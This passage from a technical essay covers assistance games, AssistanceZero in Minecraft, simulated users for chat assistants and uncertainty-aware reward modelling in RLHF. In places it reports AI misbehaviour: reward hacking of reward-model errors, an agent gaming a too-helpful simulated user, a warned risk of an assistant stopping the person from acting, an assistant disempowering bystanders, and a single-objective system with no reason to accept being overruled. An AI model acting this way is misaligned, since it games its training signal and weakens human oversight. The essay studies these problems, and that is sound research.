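where Q is the action's average return scaled to lie between 0 and 1, N(h) is the number of simulations that have chosen an action at h, N(h, a) is the number that chose a, and c is a constant. The search then draws a human action from the network's prediction, applies the rules of the game to get the next state, and averages the reward over the predicted goals. When it reaches a new history, it runs the network there and uses the value output instead of simulating the rest of the game.

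These steps follow the Bellman equation for planning with a belief. The goal prediction gives the average reward, the human-action prediction gives the probability of each observation, and running the network on the longer history gives the updated belief. POMCP, by contrast, keeps one sampled goal throughout each simulation.

The policy output makes 20,000 actions manageable. Suppose c is 1 and the search has run 16 simulations from some history. An untried action with a policy probability of 0.1 gets a bonus of 0.4, while one with a probability of 0.0001 gets 0.0004, so the search will probably never try the second action. The search also chooses the kind of action, such as placing a block, before it chooses the location and the type of block. It ran 100 simulations per action in training and 20 in tests.

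### Paying for the planning in training

During training, the simulator picks a house, the human model starts building it, and the assistant chooses its actions by searching. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy towards the actions the search chose most often, and the value towards the reward the pair collected. It also adjusts the human-action prediction towards what the human model did, and the goal prediction towards the house the simulator picked.

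This training takes the place of Bayes' rule. Suppose we train such a network on the small kitchen example from the beginning. Five in six of the simulated people who add tomatoes first want soup, so the network minimizes its average error (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right meal) by predicting soup for them with probability 5/6. Bayes' rule gives the same probability.

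The assistant trained for 500 rounds, each with 64 steps in 256 parallel games, or about 8.2 million steps in total. At 100 simulations per step, it ran about 820 million simulations, most of which required running the network. The table shows how the trained assistants did on new houses with a human model that imitates people.

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Share built by assistant |
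|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, standard | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search in use | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

The best version of PPO received extra guidance on which blocks to place and was rewarded only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding an assistant this way could encourage it to keep the person from acting so that it can do the work itself.

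Turning off the search after training made no measurable difference, although a search of more than 20 simulations might still have improved on the policy. During training, whenever the search found something better than the policy's first suggestion, the policy moved towards it, and eventually the policy did as well alone. Almost all the computation for planning therefore happened during training. The PyPI instructions for *Minecraft Building Assistance Game* suggest that users without a graphics processor sample actions directly from the policy. Lazarski and Fisac wrote in July 2026 that planning with beliefs in assistance games was still intractable at run time, but an assistant trained this way doesn't have to plan at run time.

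The network needs to remember the history. In a smaller test, a version without recurrent memory made a net contribution of −0.6 percent of the house, meaning that it set construction back slightly.

Sixteen people then tried AssistanceZero. After a practice round, each built the same house four more times, in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human player, and with an assistant trained to imitate such players. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitating assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that it learned from corrections. For example, when it had built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others.

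The imitating assistant, however, had only nine recorded games of an expert helping, and might have done better with more. It learned to predict builders' actions from 10,000 simulated games. The researchers did not test an assistant trained on human ratings, the usual method for chatbots, because a single step to the left or right is hard to judge in isolation.

### Why 10⁴⁰⁰ goals were manageable

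The network outputs ten probabilities for each of 1,100 cells, or 11,000 numbers, rather than a probability for each house. This leaves out how the cells are related. Suppose a house of 100 blocks is equally likely to be all oak or all stone. The network should predict oak with probability 1/2 for each block, but it should predict the same if the builder tosses a coin to choose between oak and stone for each block.

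The average reward depends only on the probabilities for each block, because the reward is a sum over blocks. A block that is right with probability p earns 2p − 1 on average, so the assistant can start on the parts it is fairly sure of, such as the foundation, before it knows what the rest looks like. After the person places an oak block, the network makes new predictions from the longer history and can raise the probability of oak in all the other cells.

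This shortcut would fail if the pair earned a reward only for a finished house, as they do for a finished meal in the kitchen. The all-oak house has a probability of 1/2, but multiplying the predictions for its 100 blocks gives about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Separate rewards for each block also give the search and the training feedback throughout the game, rather than only at the end.

The person's own actions have to be valued more carefully. Someone who places an oak block probably wants oak there, so the search has to value that action using the agent's belief after seeing it. Using the earlier belief would repeat the mistake of the robot that undervalued the caterer.

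A fast simulator was just as important. It runs about 100 times as fast as Minecraft and reveals the true goal of every practice game. Outside games, people rarely leave a record of exactly what they wanted. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train a model to infer goals without such records. The model lists several possible goals and gives each a probability q(θ), and its reward in training is

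Σ q(θ) log[P(actions | θ) P(θ)] − Σ q(θ) log q(θ).

If the list contains every possible goal, this score is largest when q is the correct Bayesian belief. In the kitchen, after the person adds tomatoes, a model that is certain of soup scores −1.39 and one that stays at even odds scores −1.50. The correct belief, a 5/6 probability of soup, scores −1.20. A planner or a language model must estimate P(actions | θ) during training, but the trained model then produces its belief in a single pass. In Zhang and colleagues' formulation, the assistant then mixes the actions it would take for each goal on the list. The assistant therefore saves computation on inference but does not plan how to learn more about the person's goal.

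### Choosing a human model

AssistanceZero can learn only from its interactions with a simulated person, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. They recorded 18 games by five people and measured how well each model predicted the players' actions. The table shows the prediction error (cross-entropy, lower is better) of four of the models for people building alone.

| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
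|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for reward with PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Trained for reward with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The models trained for reward built far too fast. Pure imitation predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. The piKL model, which uses the imitation model to guide a search for reward, matched people's speed closely. If the reported errors use natural logarithms, piKL typically gave a probability of about 14 percent to what the person actually did. The PPO model, which the researchers intended to approximate Boltzmann-rational behaviour, gave about one in 200,000.

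The researchers trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all eight. Assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, and those trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst.

More computation cannot make up for an inaccurate model of human behavior. Suppose that 30 percent of real people who want soup and 20 percent of those who want a sandwich add tomatoes first. Seeing someone add tomatoes first should then raise the probability that they want soup from 1/2 to 3/5. If the network trains on simulated people for whom these rates are 50 and 10 percent, more training brings its prediction closer to 5/6. A deeper search would use the same wrong prediction.

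Learning from more players can provide better data. Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* presents an open-source extension of AssistanceZero that learns from people's actions in Minecraft.

### Assistants that use language

Laidlaw and colleagues also proposed an assistance game for chatbots, in which the actions would be messages and θ would be a description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested a very similar arrangement in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. Their simulated users had an intent visible to the judges but not to the assistant. They trained several assistants, changing only the simulated user, and had 283 people compare the results.

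People preferred the trained assistant to the original only 51 percent of the time, no better than chance, when an ordinary language model had played the user in training. They preferred it 58 percent of the time when the simulator was a model fine-tuned on messages from real users. Using larger ordinary models did not close the gap. On a benchmark of real requests, the assistant trained with an ordinary model beat the original 60 percent of the time when the simulator had 14 billion parameters and 63 percent when it had 32 billion. With fine-tuned simulators, the assistant won 68 percent of the time when the simulator had only 7 billion parameters and 75 percent when it had 32 billion.

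Suh and colleagues used neither tree search nor explicit goal prediction, although PPO had failed without them in Minecraft. Their task was probably easier to learn this way because conversations had at most five exchanges, compared with 1,500 steps in Minecraft, and the assistant had already learned a lot about what people ask for.

A simulated user that is too helpful can teach an agent bad habits. In early experiments for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), an agent learned to ask whether the user had anything to add, because the simulated user responded by revealing the next part of its hidden goal. This earned high rewards in training but did not work on harder tasks, so the researchers trained the agent with a stricter simulated user. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that assistants performed worse in tests when the simulated users were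 more realistic.

Other researchers are using the simulator itself to guide training. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) uses the simulated user's hidden beliefs and goals to train the assistant, which does not need them as inputs once trained. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) takes the reward from the simulator instead of a separate judge, which greatly reduced the computation for training and produced better assistants.

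*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains an assistant on existing text, without inferring a reward, to increase the user's ability to bring about the changes they want and to leave important decisions to them. In a study, 18 people preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78 percent of the time. The assistant made 38 percent fewer suggestions, and people accepted them more often.

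## Do practical systems fall back on a single objective?

The difficulty of planning with a belief suggests an argument about what developers will build. It has three premises:

1. Planning with a belief over objectives is intractable.
2. Developers choose the method that takes the least computation among those that perform well enough.
3. The method that takes the least computation optimizes one estimated objective.

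If all three hold, practical systems will optimize a point estimate of the objective even when their developers know it may be wrong. Such a system has no reason to ask questions and, as in the off-switch game, no reason of its own to let a person overrule it. Developers train most language models on a point estimate, but the computation needed for planning only partly explains why.

### How developers train language models

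In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and the developer fits a reward model to their choices. The reward model gives one score r(x, y) to each answer y to a prompt x. The developer then adjusts the language model π to maximize

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀),

where π₀ is the model before this stage, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, and β sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point.

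Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, call current reward models "deterministic point estimators". The baseline in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) is a standard method that also uses a reward model of this kind.

For mathematics and programming, developers can replace the reward model with a grader, a program that checks the answer or runs tests on the code. For work that no program can check, another language model may score the answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A rubric that gives two points for accuracy and one for brevity fixes how much each is worth, so it is also a point estimate.

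In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic described a document it uses in training. The document mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but it sets firm rules for some high-stakes cases. It tells Claude to put safety first when aims conflict, which includes not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. This priority rule responds to uncertainty about the objective without requiring anyone to compute a belief about it.

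### How much of this computation explains

Planning with a belief takes no extra search if the episode ends after the model gives one answer. The mean-reward theorem applies because the model cannot learn anything about θ in time to use it, the expression above is linear in r, and the KL term does not depend on θ. A developer with a belief over reward functions should therefore train on their average. Intractable planning cannot explain why single-answer training uses one reward function, because an exact Bayesian would use one too.

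A Bayesian agent, however, would use the average reward function under its belief, while an ordinary reward model is only the best fit to the data. The difference matters because training favors answers with high scores. Suppose 16 answers are equally good and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the 16 scores will exceed the true reward by 1.77 on average. A correct posterior average does not have this bias, because it equals the expected reward of every answer given the data, including the answer with the highest average. When training raises scores by exploiting such errors without improving the answers, researchers call it reward hacking. The bound on reward errors implies that accuracy on typical answers gives little protection against this.

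In longer conversations, by contrast, the user's next message is evidence about what they want, so the model faces the planning problem described in earlier sections. Exact planning is intractable there in general, but the argument for falling back on a single objective also requires good approximations to be intractable. AssistanceZero handled more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals by planning during training, and Lazarski and Fisac's action-separable games have exact solutions that are easy to compute.

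Using a single objective takes the least computation, but sometimes the saving is tiny. In one of the methods that *RewardUQ* compares, a language model summarizes a prompt and answer as a list of d numbers, z, and a weighted sum θ·z gives the score. If the belief about the weights θ is Gaussian, the standard deviation of the score is √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H is a matrix built from the comparisons seen so far. With d = 4,096, calculating this takes about 17 million multiplications. A model with eight billion parameters needs about four trillion to read an answer of 500 tokens (words or parts of words), so the uncertainty estimate adds less than a thousandth of one percent.

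Developers may have better uses for their effort than estimating uncertainty. *RewardUQ* tested four ways of estimating it, and none was consistently best. The model's size and prior training mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the underlying network fixed did much better if that network had already trained on human preferences. This fits the premise that developers look for whatever performs well enough, because a developer with spare computation might gain more from a larger or better prepared reward model. But *RewardUQ* measured only the accuracy and calibration of the scores, and did not train a language model on them.

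### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

The most common way to estimate uncertainty is an ensemble. The developer trains several reward models from different random starting points and treats their disagreement as a sign that data are scarce. The scores then have to become a single training signal. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three common rules follow from one formula,

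r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where the average is over the belief about the reward. The formula comes from a game against an adversary that may shift the belief towards low rewards but pays a price, set by β, for moving it. A very large β gives the mean. A β close to zero gives the lowest score that any member of the ensemble assigns. If the belief is Gaussian, the formula reduces to the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

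Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 10, and the other two give it 0.

| Rule | Score with β = 10 | Score with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Full formula | 7.0 | 1.6 |
| Mean minus variance/2β | 7.1 | −0.9 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0 |

With β = 1, the variance penalty pushes the result below the lowest of the ten models' scores, because the scores form two clusters and are far from Gaussian. The variance is also hard to estimate. Hahami and colleagues put the typical error at 71 percent with five models.

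The mathematics alone does not determine whether an agent should be cautious. Hahami and colleagues also derive the formula with its signs reversed, by treating high reward as evidence that an answer is optimal, and in that version uncertainty raises the score. An agent that trusts its belief and wants the highest expected reward should use the mean reward, with no adjustment for uncertainty. Penalizing uncertainty makes sense for a developer who distrusts the agent's belief or cares especially about bad outcomes.

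Most of the evidence that ensembles help predates 2025. Coste and colleagues found in 2024 that the cautious rules reduced reward hacking, according to Hahami and colleagues. Eisenstein and colleagues reached a similar conclusion that year, but noted that an ensemble's members can share the same faults. They also found that the lowest score could be a worse guide than the mean when the ensemble was small or its members were too alike.

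An ensemble of ten full reward models takes ten times as much computation to score an answer as one model does, and Pan and colleagues consider this prohibitive for large models that train on fresh answers. Developers can reduce the computation by having the members share one network, with a small separate final part for each. An ensemble can also overstate disagreement, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores doesn't change its comparisons. Two models can agree on every comparison while one scores everything 5 points higher, and this would count as disagreement unless developers corrected for it. *RewardUQ* does so by training each member to keep its scores centred on zero.

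A 2024 method by Ramé and colleagues averages the parameters of several reward models to produce one. If the models differ only in the weights of a final sum, the merged model's score is exactly the average of their scores, because (θ₁·z + θ₂·z)/2 = ((θ₁ + θ₂)/2)·z. In deeper networks the match is only approximate. The developer still has to train every model, but scoring an answer takes one pass through one network. Hahami and colleagues describe this as trading information about the spread of rewards for robustness. The merged model still gives a point estimate, though perhaps a better one.

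Pan and colleagues avoid the ensemble by training one reward model to predict several quantiles of the score. They then use held-out ratings to adjust the width of the resulting intervals. Their example shows why the width is useful. Asked for a brief tip, a model produces four answers, and the reward model gives 8 to a good short one and 20 to a long one full of buzzwords. The average of the four is 9. Training compares each answer with this average, so it discourages the good answer and strongly encourages the long one. Pan and colleagues multiply each answer's influence by

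signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance),

where the noise variance comes from the width of that answer's interval. If the signal variance is 4 and the long answer's noise variance is 36, its influence falls to a tenth.

Pan and colleagues describe the extra computation as negligible. On the half of the test answers where their model was most confident, its mean squared error was 0.013 on one data set, compared with 0.042 for the next best method. On the other two data sets the gains were small (0.387 against 0.396, and 0.383 against 0.403). The abstract also reports less reward hacking, but these experiments measured only how well the model predicted ratings. Pan and colleagues leave broader tests of language-model training to future work.

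All these methods reduce the belief about the objective to a single score before the language model trains on it. They can steer training away from answers whose value is uncertain, but the score still gives the model no incentive to find out what a user wants.

### Choosing which comparisons to collect

A developer can also use the belief to decide what to ask human raters. With posterior sampling, for example, the developer draws two reward functions from the belief, finds the answer that scores highest under each, and has a person compare the two answers.

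Asghari and colleagues instead use an ensemble to choose which answers a rater compares. For each prompt, their nine-billion-parameter language model writes 16 answers. One hundred small heads on the reward model each predict the probability that a rater would prefer one answer in a pair to the other, and the algorithm submits the pair whose predicted probabilities have the largest variance.

Variance across the heads' predictions is a better guide here than how close their average is to 50 percent. If every head predicts 50 percent, the rater's choice provides no information about which head is right. If half the heads predict 10 percent and half predict 90 percent, the average is still 50 percent, but the choice provides about 0.53 bits of information about which half is right.

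With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched standard RLHF with 200,000. At one minute per comparison, that would save about 3,000 hours of human work. The additional heads increased the number of parameters by less than 5 percent. However, the tenfold reduction reflects two changes, because the new method also updates the language model continually, while the standard one collects all its comparisons first. Asghari and colleagues found that continual updating alone did much better than the standard method. The experiments used a larger reward model in place of human raters, and the paper's thousandfold saving at a million comparisons is an extrapolation.

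The hundred heads only select the comparisons, and the language model trains on a separate head that gives a point estimate of the reward. This division makes sense given the mean-reward theorem, because uncertainty is useful to the developer while more comparisons can still arrive, but a model that must answer at once needs only a single reward function.

### Training models to ask

A model that can ask its user questions needs a reason to do so, and single-answer training may instead teach it not to ask. Laidlaw and colleagues make this criticism of RLHF. For example, suppose 60 percent of people who send a certain request mean one thing and 40 percent mean another. The model can answer the more common reading or ask which one they meant. If each rater prefers the right answer to a question, and a question to the wrong answer, then 60 percent of raters will prefer the model to answer without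 asking.

The immediate answer wins 60 percent of the comparisons. A reward model fitted to them scores it log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, above the question, so training discourages asking. The scores would be the same if the wrong answer made the person lose their files, because these comparisons record only which option each rater preferred, not by how much.

Now suppose that training scores the finished conversation, with 1 for the right result, 0 for the wrong one and a penalty c for the extra exchange. Asking scores 1 − c and guessing scores 0.6 on average, so the model should ask if c is below 0.4. If a wrong result scores −10, guessing averages −3.4 and asking is better for any c below 4.4. The developer has to score the outcome and supply someone to answer the question, but nobody has to write down a belief.

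In training, another language model usually plays the user, and it has to generate a reply to every message. The gains have been modest so far, even in Suh and colleagues' study when the simulated user had learned from real messages. That study measured the effect of everything the assistant learned, so the benefit of its questions alone could be larger or smaller. Asking also takes up the user's time. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* argues that questions interrupt people's work and can make an assistant feel like a burden.

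### Other explanations

The way developers score answers can therefore discourage questions even if computation is unlimited. Lazarski and Fisac likewise criticize training on people's approval of individual outputs because it tends to neglect their later effects.

A second obstacle is that assistance games require a model of the human. RLHF does not need one, because its raters judge finished answers. Suh and colleagues' results suggest that this obstacle is serious. Training the simulated user on real messages helped more than making it larger, because it had lacked data about people.

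Developers may also know too little about each user. They pool comparisons from many people, so an ensemble of reward models trained on this data measures uncertainty about the preferences of the whole group. Suppose 60 percent of users like short answers and 40 percent like long ones. After a million comparisons, all the reward models will predict that short answers win 60 percent of the time, so the ensemble's estimate of uncertainty will be close to zero, even though the assistant still can't tell which kind of user it is talking to. Estimating uncertainty about the reward model may take little compute, but it can't replace a belief about the individual user, which the assistant has to form from a few messages.

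Finally, companies may think customers want answers rather than questions, though there is little direct evidence on this. In the programming study in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, most participants preferred the assistant that offered less. This suggests that a more restrained assistant can sell, but neither assistant asked questions.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If computation is the main obstacle, developers should start using explicit beliefs as the computation becomes easier. If the obstacle is the human model, better records of real conversations should help more than larger simulators. If the obstacle is that developers score single answers, models should start to ask useful questions as soon as developers score whole conversations, with no other change. The calculation above and the results with simulated users favour the last two explanations for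 ordinary chat. Computation is a more plausible obstacle in long tasks with many possible actions, such as the Minecraft game, where a standard learning method failed even with a fixed human model.

### Uncertainty without an explicit belief

A network may also behave as if it had a belief although no part of it was designed to store one. Suppose that each training episode draws a different θ, hides it from the network and rewards the network according to it. Training then tries to maximize

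Σ P(θ) E[total reward | π, θ],

where the policy π can depend on the history but not on θ. This is the Bayesian planning objective from the beginning, so the best possible network acts exactly like an agent that updates a belief and plans with it. A model that writes code for tests it cannot see is in this position, because the tests vary from task to task and the request is only partial evidence about them.

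When training uses one fixed reward model, the same function scores every answer, so the network can learn that function and does not have to handle different values of θ.

Training may not find the best network even when one exists. PPO failed in the Minecraft game even though the hidden house changed every time and the network had a recurrent memory to keep track of the evidence. Removing the memory slightly increased the share of the house that the assistant built, to 2.2 percent.

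A test of whether a trained model has an implicit belief should look at what the model does, because it can learn to say "I'm not sure" as a stock phrase. The ask-or-act example provides such a test. As before, a1 and a2 are worth 10 or −10 depending on θ, the safe action is worth 3, and p is the probability of θ1. The table compares three planners with a model that has only learned to ask whenever two readings are possible.

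| Situation | Plans with the belief | Plans for the average reward | Plans for the likeliest objective | Asks out of habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.6, asking costs 1 | Asks | Safe action | a1 | Asks |
| p = 0.6, asking costs 8 | Safe action | Safe action | a1 | Asks |
| p = 0.97, asking costs 1 | a1 | a1 | a1 | Asks |
| p = 0.6, asking costs 1, safe action worth 11 | Safe action | Safe action | Safe action | Asks |

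No single row is enough to identify a model that plans with a belief. The model has to change its behaviour in the right places as the probabilities and payoffs change, including in kinds of task that were absent from its training.

Researchers could also test whether a simple classifier can recover the correct probability of each θ from the network's internal activity. If it can, the network carries that information but may not use it. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers would have to alter that activity and check whether the model's questions and actions change as the new probabilities require.

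An implicit belief would remove the need for an explicit calculation at run time, but it covers only the kinds of goal the developer included in training. Nobody can easily check which possibilities it excludes.

### Helping without inferring the goal

Some researchers avoid the unknown objective altogether. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, train an assistant to increase a person's influence over what happens, whatever the person wants. They measure influence as

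Σ γᵗ I(human action at step t; later state | current state),

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that the person's action reveals about a later state. If someone is equally likely to choose either of two doors and each leads to a different room, the choice is worth 1 bit. If boxes block the way so that both choices end in the same place, it is worth nothing. An assistant that moves the boxes has increased the person's influence by 1 bit without knowing which room they wanted. The established name for such influence is empowerment.

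The assistant learns to estimate the probability of a later state with and without knowing the person's action, and its reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the two estimates. It then trains with ordinary reinforcement learning. It has no set Θ, no belief and no search over beliefs. This supports the argument about computation, because the assistant optimizes one known objective. That objective is a stand-in for what the person wants, and evidence about the person's goal does not change it.

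Myers and colleagues proved a link between the two. If γ is close enough to 1, then

√(influence) ≤ (β/e) × (the person's average reward),

where β is the person's rationality parameter. More influence therefore guarantees a higher minimum for the average reward. But the proof assumes that the possible rewards are spread evenly over all states, and the average is taken over all of them. It does not guarantee anything for a person who wants one particular thing.

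They tested the method in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated person who imitated human players. The table shows the average rewards.

| Kitchen layout | Increases influence | Infers the reward | Acts at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

The assistant that inferred the reward was a weak competitor. In two kitchens it beat random behaviour by less than one point, if at all, and in the third it did much worse than random. It also worked from a single recovered reward, so the experiment does not compare influence with planning over a belief.

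*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* applies the idea to code completion. An existing language model estimates how predictable each stretch of a program is from the text before it. The assistant trains on the longest continuation whose total probability stays above 2^(−η), so it learns to stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. In the simulated tests η was 0.32, which required the whole continuation to have a probability of at least 80 percent. The version that people tried used η = 4, or about 6 percent. The method requires one pass over existing text and no human ratings.

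In the study with 18 people, the baseline was an untrained model that could suggest up to 20 tokens at a time. Participants accepted 8.1 percent of the trained assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2 percent of the baseline's. They later deleted 9.6 characters per accepted suggestion with the trained assistant and 12.9 with the baseline. The trained assistant's suggestions were about half as long as the baseline's, and participants did not find them significantly more relevant. All the tests used competitive programming problems, which differ from most everyday code.

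The assistant helps with the parts that nearly any plausible goal would require, much as Shah's robot could make the pie crust before it knew the filling. But unpredictable text is not always important. A programmer's choice of a variable name may be hard to guess yet make no difference to the program. The measure used in training is only an upper limit on influence, so it treats such a choice like a design decision.

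A deeper objection, raised by Myers and colleagues, is that people often want to give up options. Parents with a young child have fewer places to go on holiday, but an assistant should not discourage people from having children for that reason. Another is that a developer must decide whose influence counts. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) describe a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for everyone else to arrange their work.

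This effect was measured in simulated grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. An assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander has less influence than with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. This happened in 27 to 96 percent of the generated grids, depending on what the assistant could do and what it was trying to maximize. A more capable assistant did not always do more harm. The simulated people followed fixed rules, whereas a real bystander might find a way around the obstruction or object to it.

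### What a fair comparison would measure

These experiments don't show whether keeping a belief about the objective is worth the computation, because they change several things at once. For example, AssistanceZero and PPO trained with the same human model, but only AssistanceZero ran a search at every step of training. Two methods that play the same number of games can therefore use very different amounts of computation.

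A compute-matched comparison would give every method the same total compute budget, covering reward model training, simulated users, search, and answering real users over the system's expected lifetime. A developer who uses a point estimate should be free to use the saved compute for a larger model or more training, since *RewardUQ* found that model size and preparation matter a great deal. Human comparisons need a separate budget because Asghari and colleagues' method reduces the number of comparisons, not the computation for each one.

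The methods should also differ in one respect at a time. The first would train a point estimate on single answers, and the second would train it on whole conversations. The third would add hidden goals that vary between conversations, without an explicit belief about them, and the fourth would add that belief and a planner. If most of the improvement came with the second method, scoring single answers would have been the main problem. If it came only with the fourth, the argument from computation would be much stronger.

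The outcome should be what people achieved according to their own judgement, because a score from the reward model would reward the methods that exploit its errors. It should also take account of their effort. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* has a measure of this kind for programming: a failed program scores 0, and a correct one scores

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written).

Someone who reads 1,000 tokens of suggestions and writes 200 to reach a working program scores 0.82. A similar measure for conversations could count the time people spend answering questions and correcting wrong guesses. Researchers should report the worst cases as well as the average, because having an assistant ask before deleting files may improve the average only slightly.

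The comparison needs to include tasks ranging from clear requests to ambiguous ones with serious consequences. On a clear request, the value of information is zero, so maintaining a belief over objectives can only add computation. The comparison should also cover several compute budgets, since a planner that maintains a belief may do worse than one that uses a point estimate at a small budget but better at a larger one.
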